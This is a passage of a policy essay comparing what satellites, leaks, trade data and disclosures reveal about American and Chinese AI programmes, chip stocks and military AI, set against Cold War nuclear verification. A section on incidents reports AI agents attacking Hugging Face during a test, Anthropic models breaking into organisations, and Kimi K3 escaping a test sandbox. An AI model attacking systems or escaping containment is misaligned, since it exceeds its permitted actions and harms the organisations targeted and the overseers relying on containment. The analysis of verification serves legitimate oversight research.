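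Even a perfect count of warheads is little help in predicting what a government will do next. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it predicted almost 500 by 2020. Both forecasts were much too high, as Responsible Statecraft notes. In 2020 the Pentagon predicted that the stockpile would at least double within a decade, but it roughly tripled in four years. Because the forecasts erred in both directions, readers can't correct for them by always adjusting up or always adjusting down.

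The premise that the stronger side can already see its rival's forces is mostly true for launchers and mostly false for warheads. It is false for plans, except where a government has already started digging. A rival's declaration of its warheads would tell Washington a great deal, but only if Washington could believe the number, and satellites are little help in checking it.

### Who has the satellites now

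The other half of the argument is that the weaker side sees much less. This was true of China for most of the nuclear age but is becoming less so. The Pentagon counted more than 359 Chinese satellites for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance in January 2024, over three times as many as in 2018. In 2025 the US Space Force said the PLA had access to more than 510, carrying cameras, radars and radio receivers. The two offices may have counted differently, and the totals don't distinguish small satellites with weak cameras from large ones.

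The United States doesn't publish a comparable figure for itself. The NRO has said that it launched more than 200 satellites in about two years, and its best cameras are probably still better than China's. But China doesn't need the best cameras to count the 450 American silos, which have been in the same fields since the 1960s. Each country would gain little from the other declaring its launchers, so the large imbalance in the earlier launcher example has mostly disappeared. The two countries are still unequal in their ability to track things that move, such as submarines at sea.

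Countries without spy satellites can now buy satellite images. Morić and Korda obtained commercial radar images, which work at night and through cloud, of a Russian submarine base and a Russian air base, and show how software can pick out and classify the aircraft. They conclude that a state can hardly hide the construction of a large silo field any more. But buyers still depend on the seller's government. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been supplying.

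Russia and the United States have gone back to watching each other with satellites and intercepts, much as they did under SALT. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 and stopped sending data, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In its last compliance reports, the State Department was confident that Russia had not greatly exceeded the treaty's limits, but thought it might have gone slightly over the limit on deployed warheads for part of 2024. The department could not be certain without inspectors, who could have counted the warheads on a missile chosen at short notice.

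The United States and Russia still warn each other before launching ballistic missiles, under a 1988 agreement. But New START was the last treaty between them that banned interference with national technical means of verification (NTM), such as satellites. At least one treaty with that ban had been in force since 1972. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile fired from the ground.

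## What satellites, intercepts and spies can reveal about AI programmes

As with a nuclear force, satellites can photograph the large parts of an AI programme but not the small parts kept indoors. Developers train and run their models in data centres full of specialised chips, and the largest data centres draw as much electricity as a city. The models and the methods for making them are files on the computers inside.

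### Buildings, power and cooling

The work of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the largest AI data centres with commercial satellite pictures, gives outsiders a fair idea of what an intelligence agency could do. Its *Methodology* explains how to tell an AI data centre from a warehouse. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside, where it looks like rows of boxes with fans on top. Backup diesel generators stand in a line beside the building, and there is nearly always an electrical substation nearby. When Epoch AI's analysts read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the pictures for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they already knew an Amazon site in Indiana.

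Pictures taken over months can also show when a site starts running. Huawei, China's most important maker of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows it from the first land clearing in October 2023. In June 2025 the analysts judged that one building was running because its fans showed the smeared colours that moving objects leave in satellite pictures. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above that building but none above its neighbour, which still had a crane over it. By May the neighbour's fans were turning and cars were parked in front. By August three buildings were running.

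Some of this information came from Chinese sources. Huawei had announced the site, and a local government notice said that a fourth building had completed its paperwork in September. Pictures of the cooling equipment show only how many chips a building could hold. The analysts cut their estimate of the actual number by about a quarter because the racks in the Horinger area were reportedly only 76 per cent full.

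Epoch AI estimates a site's electricity use from the number, type and size of its coolers. An estimate could in theory be twice or half the true figure. Where the analysts had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 per cent of it, and they think four in five estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. They once mistook the type of cooler at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size.

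### From a photograph to an estimate

At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. They used a model to estimate from this that the towers provide 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 MW. The computers use slightly less power than this, because lights and power supplies also give off heat.

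Suppose an analyst has estimated that another site draws 100 MW and wants to know how large a model its owner could train there in 90 days. The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip that Nvidia rates at up to 700 watts. As a general allowance for the rest of the server and the network, Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74, which gives about 1.2 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40 per cent at peak, for a total of 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts. At 1.4 kilowatts, a figure between those with and without overheads, 100 MW would power about 70,000 chips. The number could be anywhere from 59,000, if the 100 MW covers the whole site, to 82,000, if it covers only the computers.

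An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Meta reported that it got about 40 per cent of the theoretical peak when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so 35 per cent is a reasonable guess that leaves some room for breakdowns. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds. The total is therefore

70,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP).

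*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the most powerful systems of that year were trained with roughly 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so this site could train a system using about 19 times as much compute.

The analyst still has to guess which chips are inside. Epoch AI measures different chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that could do as many 8-bit operations a second. It estimates that Horinger uses 170 MW to run the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, while Colossus 2 in Memphis, which it lists as the world's largest AI data centre, uses 1,246 MW to run the equivalent of 1,475,000. That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Horinger and about 1,180 at Colossus 2. The table applies these ratios to the 100 MW example.

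| Chips in the 100 MW site | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, as at Horinger | 2.1 | 48,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| H100s, as in the example | 1.4 | 71,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Newer chips, as at Colossus 2 | 0.84 | 118,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

If the 100 MW estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range widens to between 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations, about a fivefold spread. Many developers now train with 8-bit numbers, and an analyst who counts 8-bit operations gets about twice as many from the same chips.

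All these figures assume that every chip spends 90 days training one model, but the chips might answer users' questions instead and train nothing. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, wants at least 160,000 Huawei chips for a new site in Inner Mongolia, mostly to serve users. Bloomberg learned this from people familiar with the plan, and satellite images could not have confirmed it. The calculation gives an upper limit on training, much as a count of re-entry vehicles gives an upper limit on warheads.

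### Why the pictures show less of China

Epoch AI's database covered 13 sites, all in the United States, when *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced it. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, or compute. Only three of the 86 were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps the same data, says this distribution reflects what open sources can verify, not where companies are building. The database has since grown to 99 sites and about 46 per cent of world compute, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent.

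China has more than 3 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs and production data, that 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

The same satellites fly over the United States and China, so most of the difference probably comes from local permits. American builders need them for air quality, water and construction, and many counties put them online. A permit may give the address, the owner and the number of generators, including those for buildings not yet started. Epoch AI says that without such documents it cannot see as far into a site's future. It also includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States, but has still found few in China.

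Even after analysts find a Chinese site, they may not know who owns or uses it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that one in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Visitors can sometimes find out more. Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume* reports that CNN's reporters in Ulanqab saw the names of Huawei and other companies on the buildings. According to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*, analysts from the research firm SemiAnalysis went inside another campus there and described its power system in detail, but its two customers remain unnamed.

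Counting electricity alone would also make China look stronger than it is. SemiAnalysis estimates that China has 24 gigawatts of working data-centre capacity and the United States has 56, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). That gives China 43 per cent of the American capacity, but Epoch AI estimates that it has acquired only about 14 per cent as much AI compute. The two measures aren't fully comparable, because many data centres do ordinary computing, but China's chips also do less work per watt.

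### Counting China's chips

Since the pictures cover so little of China, other analysts have tried to count its chips. In the ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria adds up the chips China bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or rented abroad. He estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. He is most certain of the figure for legal purchases, about 460,000, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales.

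His colleague Nick Corvino started instead from how much computing power China uses. He estimated that its chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running non-stop. Allowing for idle time and adding chips for training raised the figure to 558,000. He then assumed that only 20 per cent of the whole stock is working at any moment, so his estimate, which ChinaTalk published, was also 2.8 million.

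The two estimates agree closely, and the two men did not compare numbers until they had finished, but the match depends on Corvino's assumption of 20 per cent. If he had assumed 10 per cent, he would have got 5.6 million, and with 30 per cent, 1.9 million. He admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

China publishes its own totals. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a figure of 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, released at a Chinese conference. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about a thousand H100s. In May 2026 Trivium China (2026) reported from Chinese state media that Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS, roughly 17 per cent of the national total. This implies a national total of about 1,600 EFLOPS, or some 1.6 million H100s if the figures count operations in the same way. The official total could be consistent with ChinaTalk's, which includes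 chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but outsiders can't easily check it.

Smuggled chips are harder to count. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and news reports to estimate how many got through anyway. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. The indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth arrived. Reporters also found that a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's survey of the company's sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000.

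Trade records can help in the same way. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks smuggling could explain the gap.

One estimate puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows whether investigators catch a tenth of the trade or most of it. The courts have also not yet tested many of the allegations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence of diversion, but Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, has contradicted him, according to Quartz. This uncertainty remains even though American companies designed and sold the chips.

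Chinese developers can also rent American chips over the internet without importing any. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much they rent. If the cloud companies keep one, they apparently don't share it with the US government, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* Zakaria wants Washington to make the companies find out who their customers are. The United States could do this without satellites or China's consent, since the records belong to its own companies.

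### Training runs

Several groups of researchers have asked how governments could check an agreement that limits the training of AI models. They agree that a government would struggle to learn what a data centre is computing without some access to it, but they are more divided on whether a government could find the data centre.

Wasil and colleagues are the most hopeful. They define NTM more broadly than usual, counting whistleblowers, customs records, energy data and financial intelligence alongside satellites, and call the whole group "a valuable starting point". They think infrared cameras are particularly promising because the heat of thousands of chips is hard to mask. They are more cautious about estimating compute from electricity use, since such a coarse measure may catch only large violations.

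*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Few companies can make the chips, so there are few places to watch. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, which makes the size of any single building less informative. Scher and Thiergart doubt that an inspector could reliably tell training from other work by measuring power use, even with instruments on the site.

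*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) ranks satellites lower still. It describes six layers of checking, each of which might work on its own: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images are a "less robust" supplement to these. The paper says a state may be able to use its intelligence agencies without anyone's permission, but their effectiveness is unclear. The monitoring devices would give a verifier much more information, though a determined state could probably get around them until engineers have done much more work.

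Part of the disagreement is about whether satellites are meant to estimate a rival's compute or to rule out secret sites. A government can learn a lot from satellite pictures about roughly how much compute its rival has, though Epoch AI had not yet shown how much can be learned this way when the two 2024 papers came out. A government that needs to be sure there is no secret site has the same problem as the analysts of 1960, who had to photograph nearly everywhere before they could rule out a missile gap. Epoch AI has found perhaps half of the world's AI compute, most of it in a country that publishes permits. That supports Scher and Thiergart's view, although an intelligence agency can search far more thoroughly than an institute that buys its pictures.

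Signals intelligence probably reveals less about AI programmes than it did about missiles. Missiles broadcast telemetry during tests, which antennas in northern Iran could pick up, but a training run sends its data over cables inside a building. Eavesdroppers might still overhear engineers discussing the run, or break into their computers.

### Methods and model weights

The best-documented case of espionage against an American AI developer involved the theft of technical methods. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while preparing to run an AI company in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as a single machine. Google did not notice for more than a year. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

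The trial showed what one insider can take, but it gives little indication of how often this happens, because spies who go undetected are not tried. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and read employees' discussions of their technology. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual, and it did not tell the FBI. US intelligence agencies have described China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government and company networks, though that judgement covers far more than AI.

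Neither Ding nor the hacker is known to have taken model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. Weights would be the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief who has them can run the model without paying to train it. The theft may go unnoticed, because the owner still has its copy. Rivals can also imitate a model without a break-in, by training their own on its answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the United States might manage without an international agreement, at least for a while, if it kept its lead through strict export controls and very strong security around its weights. A single theft of those weights could greatly reduce that lead.

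American agencies have spied on Chinese technology companies too. The National Security Agency broke into servers at Huawei's headquarters, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden and reported by The New York Times and Der Spiegel in 2014. Huawei now makes the chips at Horinger. But in 2010 the Chinese authorities began to uncover the CIA's human sources in China, and they killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of them within about two years, The New York Times reported in 2017. The public cannot know how far the agency has recovered.

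Outsiders can learn more from leaks than from satellite images. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder discusses his company's computers, how it trains its models, and how Huawei's machines compare with Nvidia's. An analyst looking at satellite images of Horinger could only guess at these things. But a founder may exaggerate or be mistaken, so Tech Buzz China had to compare his claims with technical papers and supply-chain data.

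### Abilities and military use

Anyone can test a released model without espionage. A foreign government can use its own experts and secret test questions, and may measure the model's abilities nearly as well as the developer can. For an unreleased model, the compute that went into it gives a rough idea of how capable it might be, but better methods can get more out of the same compute, and the methods are what an outsider is least likely to know.

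Military use is probably the hardest to observe. A satellite can photograph a drone, but one that picks its own targets may look exactly like one flown remotely by a human pilot. Other evidence would have to come from exercises, intercepted orders, purchasing documents or someone inside the unit. General-purpose models add a further difficulty, because an army can use the same model for payroll and war planning.

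### Whether the American lead in satellites carries over

The American lead in satellites matters less for AI than it did for missiles in the 1960s. A data centre is large, stays in one place and takes a year or more to build, so a country doesn't need the best cameras to find one. Epoch AI uses pictures it buys from companies such as Vantor and Airbus, and free ones from a European satellite. China has hundreds of reconnaissance satellites. It can also look up the permits for American sites and read Epoch AI's database, which lists the owner, power and likely chips of dozens of them.

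Better American satellites should still help somewhat, since they can presumably return to a site more often than a Vantor customer can afford to, and their infrared sensors may show how heavily it is being used. That might narrow the range of estimates for a Chinese site from fivefold to twofold. Washington still could not tell from this whether the site was training a model or serving users.

The more useful American advantage so far has been commercial. Chinese developers wanted Nvidia's chips and American cloud services, so American company records, American prosecutions and customs data from friendly countries revealed much about Chinese compute. Export controls are now pushing Chinese companies towards Huawei, and the DeepSeek site in Inner Mongolia would run on its chips. The change is slow, as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in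 2026. But when a Chinese developer buys a Huawei chip instead of an Nvidia one, no American company has a record of the sale.

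## How open American AI is and how closed Chinese AI is

American officials who lose track of Chinese chips can still study many of the models trained on them, because most Chinese developers let anyone download their models. This openness fits badly with the usual account that American laboratories publish heavily and Chinese military work is opaque. Both claims could be true, but they compare American companies with the Chinese military. It is fairer to compare the two countries' companies and militaries separately.

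### Who releases the models

Anyone can download, inspect and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The leading American laboratories rarely release their best models this way. They sell access over the internet instead, so customers see a model's answers but not its inner workings. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and source code, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China. Developers had posted more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, more than for any other model family. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that at least seven Chinese developers release capable systems with open weights. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, also began releasing some of them,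 according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

A model's weights are probably more useful to a foreign intelligence service than most reports. The service can run the model on its own computers, question it as often as it likes and remove its safeguards to see what it can do without them, and the developer never finds out. A Chinese agency that wants to test a closed American model has to send its questions to an American company, which can record them or cut off the account.

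Washington has sometimes limited even that access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, within days of its release, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told Fortune (2026) that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict access to a model by nationality. Anthropic had already kept an earlier model, Mythos Preview, out of general release because it was so good at hacking.

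China has closed developers too. ByteDance has kept its main models closed, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026), and ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* notes that Tencent sold its flagship models as closed products. In the spring Alibaba and Z.ai, a Beijing start-up also known as Zhipu, kept some of their newest models closed, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI giants pivot toward proprietary models to drive revenue, performance* (2026). Neither said it was giving up open releases. Their reasons seem to have been commercial. A company can't easily charge for a model that anyone can download, and the largest models are becoming too big for most customers to run anyway. In November Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights.

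### Beijing's draft export rules

In July, Chinese officials were reportedly discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, partly because American models such as Mythos had alarmed the government (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17 (Jincheng Tongda & Neal, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026). The banned group includes models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, and tools that write malicious code to attack critical infrastructure (Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026).

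For open-weight models the important part is a licence requirement that covers weights, architecture, source code and training methods. It applies to any model that passes one of three thresholds, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) goes through in detail:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations of compute to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
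- It ranks in the world's top ten on a public comparison of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or something similar.

Epoch AI estimates that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models exceeded the second threshold, including Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot AI, and two versions of Qwen 3.8. The third is so loosely worded that it could cover a model that does well on one narrow measure.

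The exceptions are wide. The ministry would exempt technology that is already public, and it promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Foreigners could still use a covered model through a website or an app. A company could gain by publishing its next model before the rules take effect. In December, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the controls as a proposal.

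One part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register with the ministry before they export any of the listed technologies, including by licensing model weights abroad. Six days later, a social media account linked to state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another start-up, had registered open releases, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Beijing has let the releases continue, but it now has a record of them and may soon be able to stop one.

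This sequence is hard to reconcile with the argument of Chinese strategists that openness favours the strong. If they were right about AI, Chinese companies would have hidden their models while they were behind and opened up as they caught up. ChinaTalk argues that the companies won trust and users by publishing while they were behind the Americans. Officials now want more control as the gap narrows. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Chinese experts say that China used to import technology and now exports it as well, so it has to keep its core technologies from leaking out. The strategists were writing about missiles, though, and an army that reveals where its launchers are gains nothing comparable to the customers a company can win by giving away a second-best model.

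Foreigners may also learn less from released models than they used to. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their newest models' ability to help with cyberattacks before releasing them. If the companies did this by leaving hacking material out of the training data, the public version is the only one. If they did it after training, they may still have a more dangerous version internally, and foreigners who test the public one would underestimate it.

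Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that the Chinese may "have things privately that are really, really good". China's limited compute makes this somewhat less likely, but nobody can rule it out by looking at the models that companies publish. The same is true of American laboratories, which also keep unreleased models.

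### What developers publish about their models

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to publish the model's size, architecture, training data or compute, citing competition and safety. Other leading American laboratories have mostly done the same since. Chinese developers usually describe a model's architecture, which anyone with the weights could largely work out anyway, and they explain many of their training methods in technical reports. But according to ChinaTalk, they withhold the training data, the software that prepares it and the code that runs the training. The source code Luong mentions is therefore probably only what a user needs to run the model, and a rival would need more than that to make one.

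DeepSeek also reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At the 35 per cent efficiency assumed in the earlier satellite example, that is roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A satellite photograph could not have shown how much compute a particular model used. DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments, and outsiders have to take the company's word for it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published nothing comparable about their recent flagship models.

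*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an academic study by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), gave 13 developers a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclosed. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of the fall came from harder questions, since 55 of the 100 were new and only nine were unchanged. Companies also became less cooperative. Seven submitted a report on their practices, compared with 14 the year before, and some stopped publishing information they had previously published.

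The scores only modestly support the idea that American companies are more open than Chinese ones. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged 30, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged about 40, judging from the published averages. But IBM scored 95 and Elon Musk's xAI scored 14, so the differences among American companies were far larger than the difference between the two countries. The Chinese companies did not send in reports, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves, which probably lowered those companies' scores. The researchers also had to collect Anthropic's information themselves.

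The index was also designed to show how well the public can hold companies to account, not how much a rival government could learn from them. It gives a company one point for releasing its weights and one point for publishing its policy on protecting whistleblowers, though a Chinese or American intelligence officer would value the two very differently.

American companies have a clearer lead in publishing what their models can do and how dangerous they might be. They do this mainly through system cards, which report a model's abilities, tests and risks. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Researchers had already published the kind of results that few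 armies would release about a weapon, describing how Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them for as little as $50 a run.

System cards have limits as evidence. Wan and colleagues found that companies often say too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed to what extent its model had seen the test questions during training. A Chinese reader of an American system card therefore learns what the company believes, or wants readers to believe, and can check only part of it.

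In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts, one of whom runs a research institute in Beijing, gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D and DeepSeek got a D-, but two American companies scored about the same, with a D+ for Meta and a D for xAI. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators cover voluntary commitments, such as reporting to a G7 process and answering the institute's own survey, and Chinese companies have less reason to take part in some of these. All three Chinese companies got failing grades for risk assessment, and none had published a safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out the risks it watches for and what it will do about them.

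### Incidents and threats

The largest gap between the two countries' companies is in what they tell the public about misuse and accidents. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, reviewed 30 American and Chinese companies in *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025). It found that 60 per cent of the American companies published detailed information on new risks involving their products or customers, and none of the Chinese companies did. The review is part of a project that campaigns for the United States to win the AI race, so the think tank had a motive to find such a gap. But the Future of Life Institute's grades point the same way, and its panel was willing to fail American companies.

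American companies have sometimes disclosed embarrassing incidents. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own AI agents had probably done it during a test. OpenAI published a technical report in August. It also let METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigate, and METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The companies chose when to disclose, and the earliest Anthropic case took about three months to become public, but Chinese officials could then read about all of these incidents for free.

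Under Chinese rules of August 2023, a company whose chatbot produces illegal content, or whose users misuse it, must promptly stop the output, correct the problem and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). An earlier rule on deepfakes is similar. Reviewers for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) thought that these binding duties gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones in some respects. The Chinese government may therefore know a lot about accidents at Chinese companies that foreigners don't, and it would then have something to offer in an exchange.

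Outsiders do report some incidents involving Chinese models, partly because the models are open. Researchers at CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment belonging to the British government's AI Security Institute, though it did not go on to attack companies' websites.

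### What is public about American military AI

The Defense Department publishes its budget requests, unclassified contract notices and directive on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't define "appropriate" precisely, and the department doesn't routinely publish the reviews. Still, a Chinese officer can read the rule and learn who has to sign and when they can waive it.

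The companies' rules and their disputes with the government are also public. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each moved away from earlier bans on military use, and outsiders could follow the changes. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, the company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. A similar dispute between the PLA and Alibaba would probably not become public.

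Less is public about how the American military uses AI in operations. AI helped to choose targets in the campaign against Iran, according to the Future of Life Institute. When reporters pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He argued that the use did not break the company's rules because a human had made the final decision. If the head of the company that made the model doesn't know, a foreign analyst relying on public sources won't either.

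This is a single case, and an ugly one, so it drew more attention than routine use would. But it suggests how American openness works in military AI. The public learns that the army uses a system, who supplies it and what the rules say. It learns much less about how well the system works or how far officers rely on it, which a rival would most want to know.

### What analysts have learned about the PLA

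For several years foreigners could learn a surprising amount about Chinese military AI from the PLA's published requests for bids. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 unclassified requests from 2023 and 2024. They used software to pick out and translate the requests related to AI, then read a large share themselves and checked their analysis against the Chinese text.

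Probasco and colleagues found some of the requests "surprisingly transparent and specific", even on subjects that China usually keeps secret. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for tools to find American ships and submarines, jam satellite communications, make deepfakes or recover deleted data from phones. One request, for a tool to test encryption methods, named what was probably a standard that the Japanese government used until 2013. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones.

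The likely reason is that the PLA wanted bids from commercial companies that had never worked for it. An army has to tell new suppliers what it wants to buy. As long as private companies lead in AI, both armies will probably have to reveal more about their plans than they did when state arms factories were building missiles.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations in the same two years. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA still led, though an analyst who read only the requests might have concluded that Chinese start-ups were taking over military AI.

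Several notices named DeepSeek. One asked for a system that would use DeepSeek's model to command a group of unmanned vehicles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The PLA can download the model like anyone else, so the notices do not show that DeepSeek works with the army. Alibaba and Z.ai have denied American allegations of military ties. The model's openness also helps the United States, since American analysts can download whichever version the PLA started from and look for its weaknesses. The PLA cannot download the models that the Pentagon gets from Anthropic or OpenAI.

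Analysts combine the notices with Chinese military writing, parades and official American assessments. The Pentagon, which reports to Congress on the PLA every year, describes a doctrine of paralysing an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command systems, with AI helping to find the weak points. Chinese commanders seem to want AI advice because they distrust their own officers' judgement. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that a military parade in Beijing in September 2025 featured unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted ones. Neither parades nor satellite photographs can show whether such machines pick their own targets.

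The requests have similar gaps. They show what the PLA wanted, but Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether a supplier delivered it, whether it worked or whether any unit adopted it. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments. The set contained no major weapons systems or classified documents. American analysts had the same trouble during the missile gap, when they learned about Soviet tests, but not about deployment, from radars, intercepts and U-2 flights.

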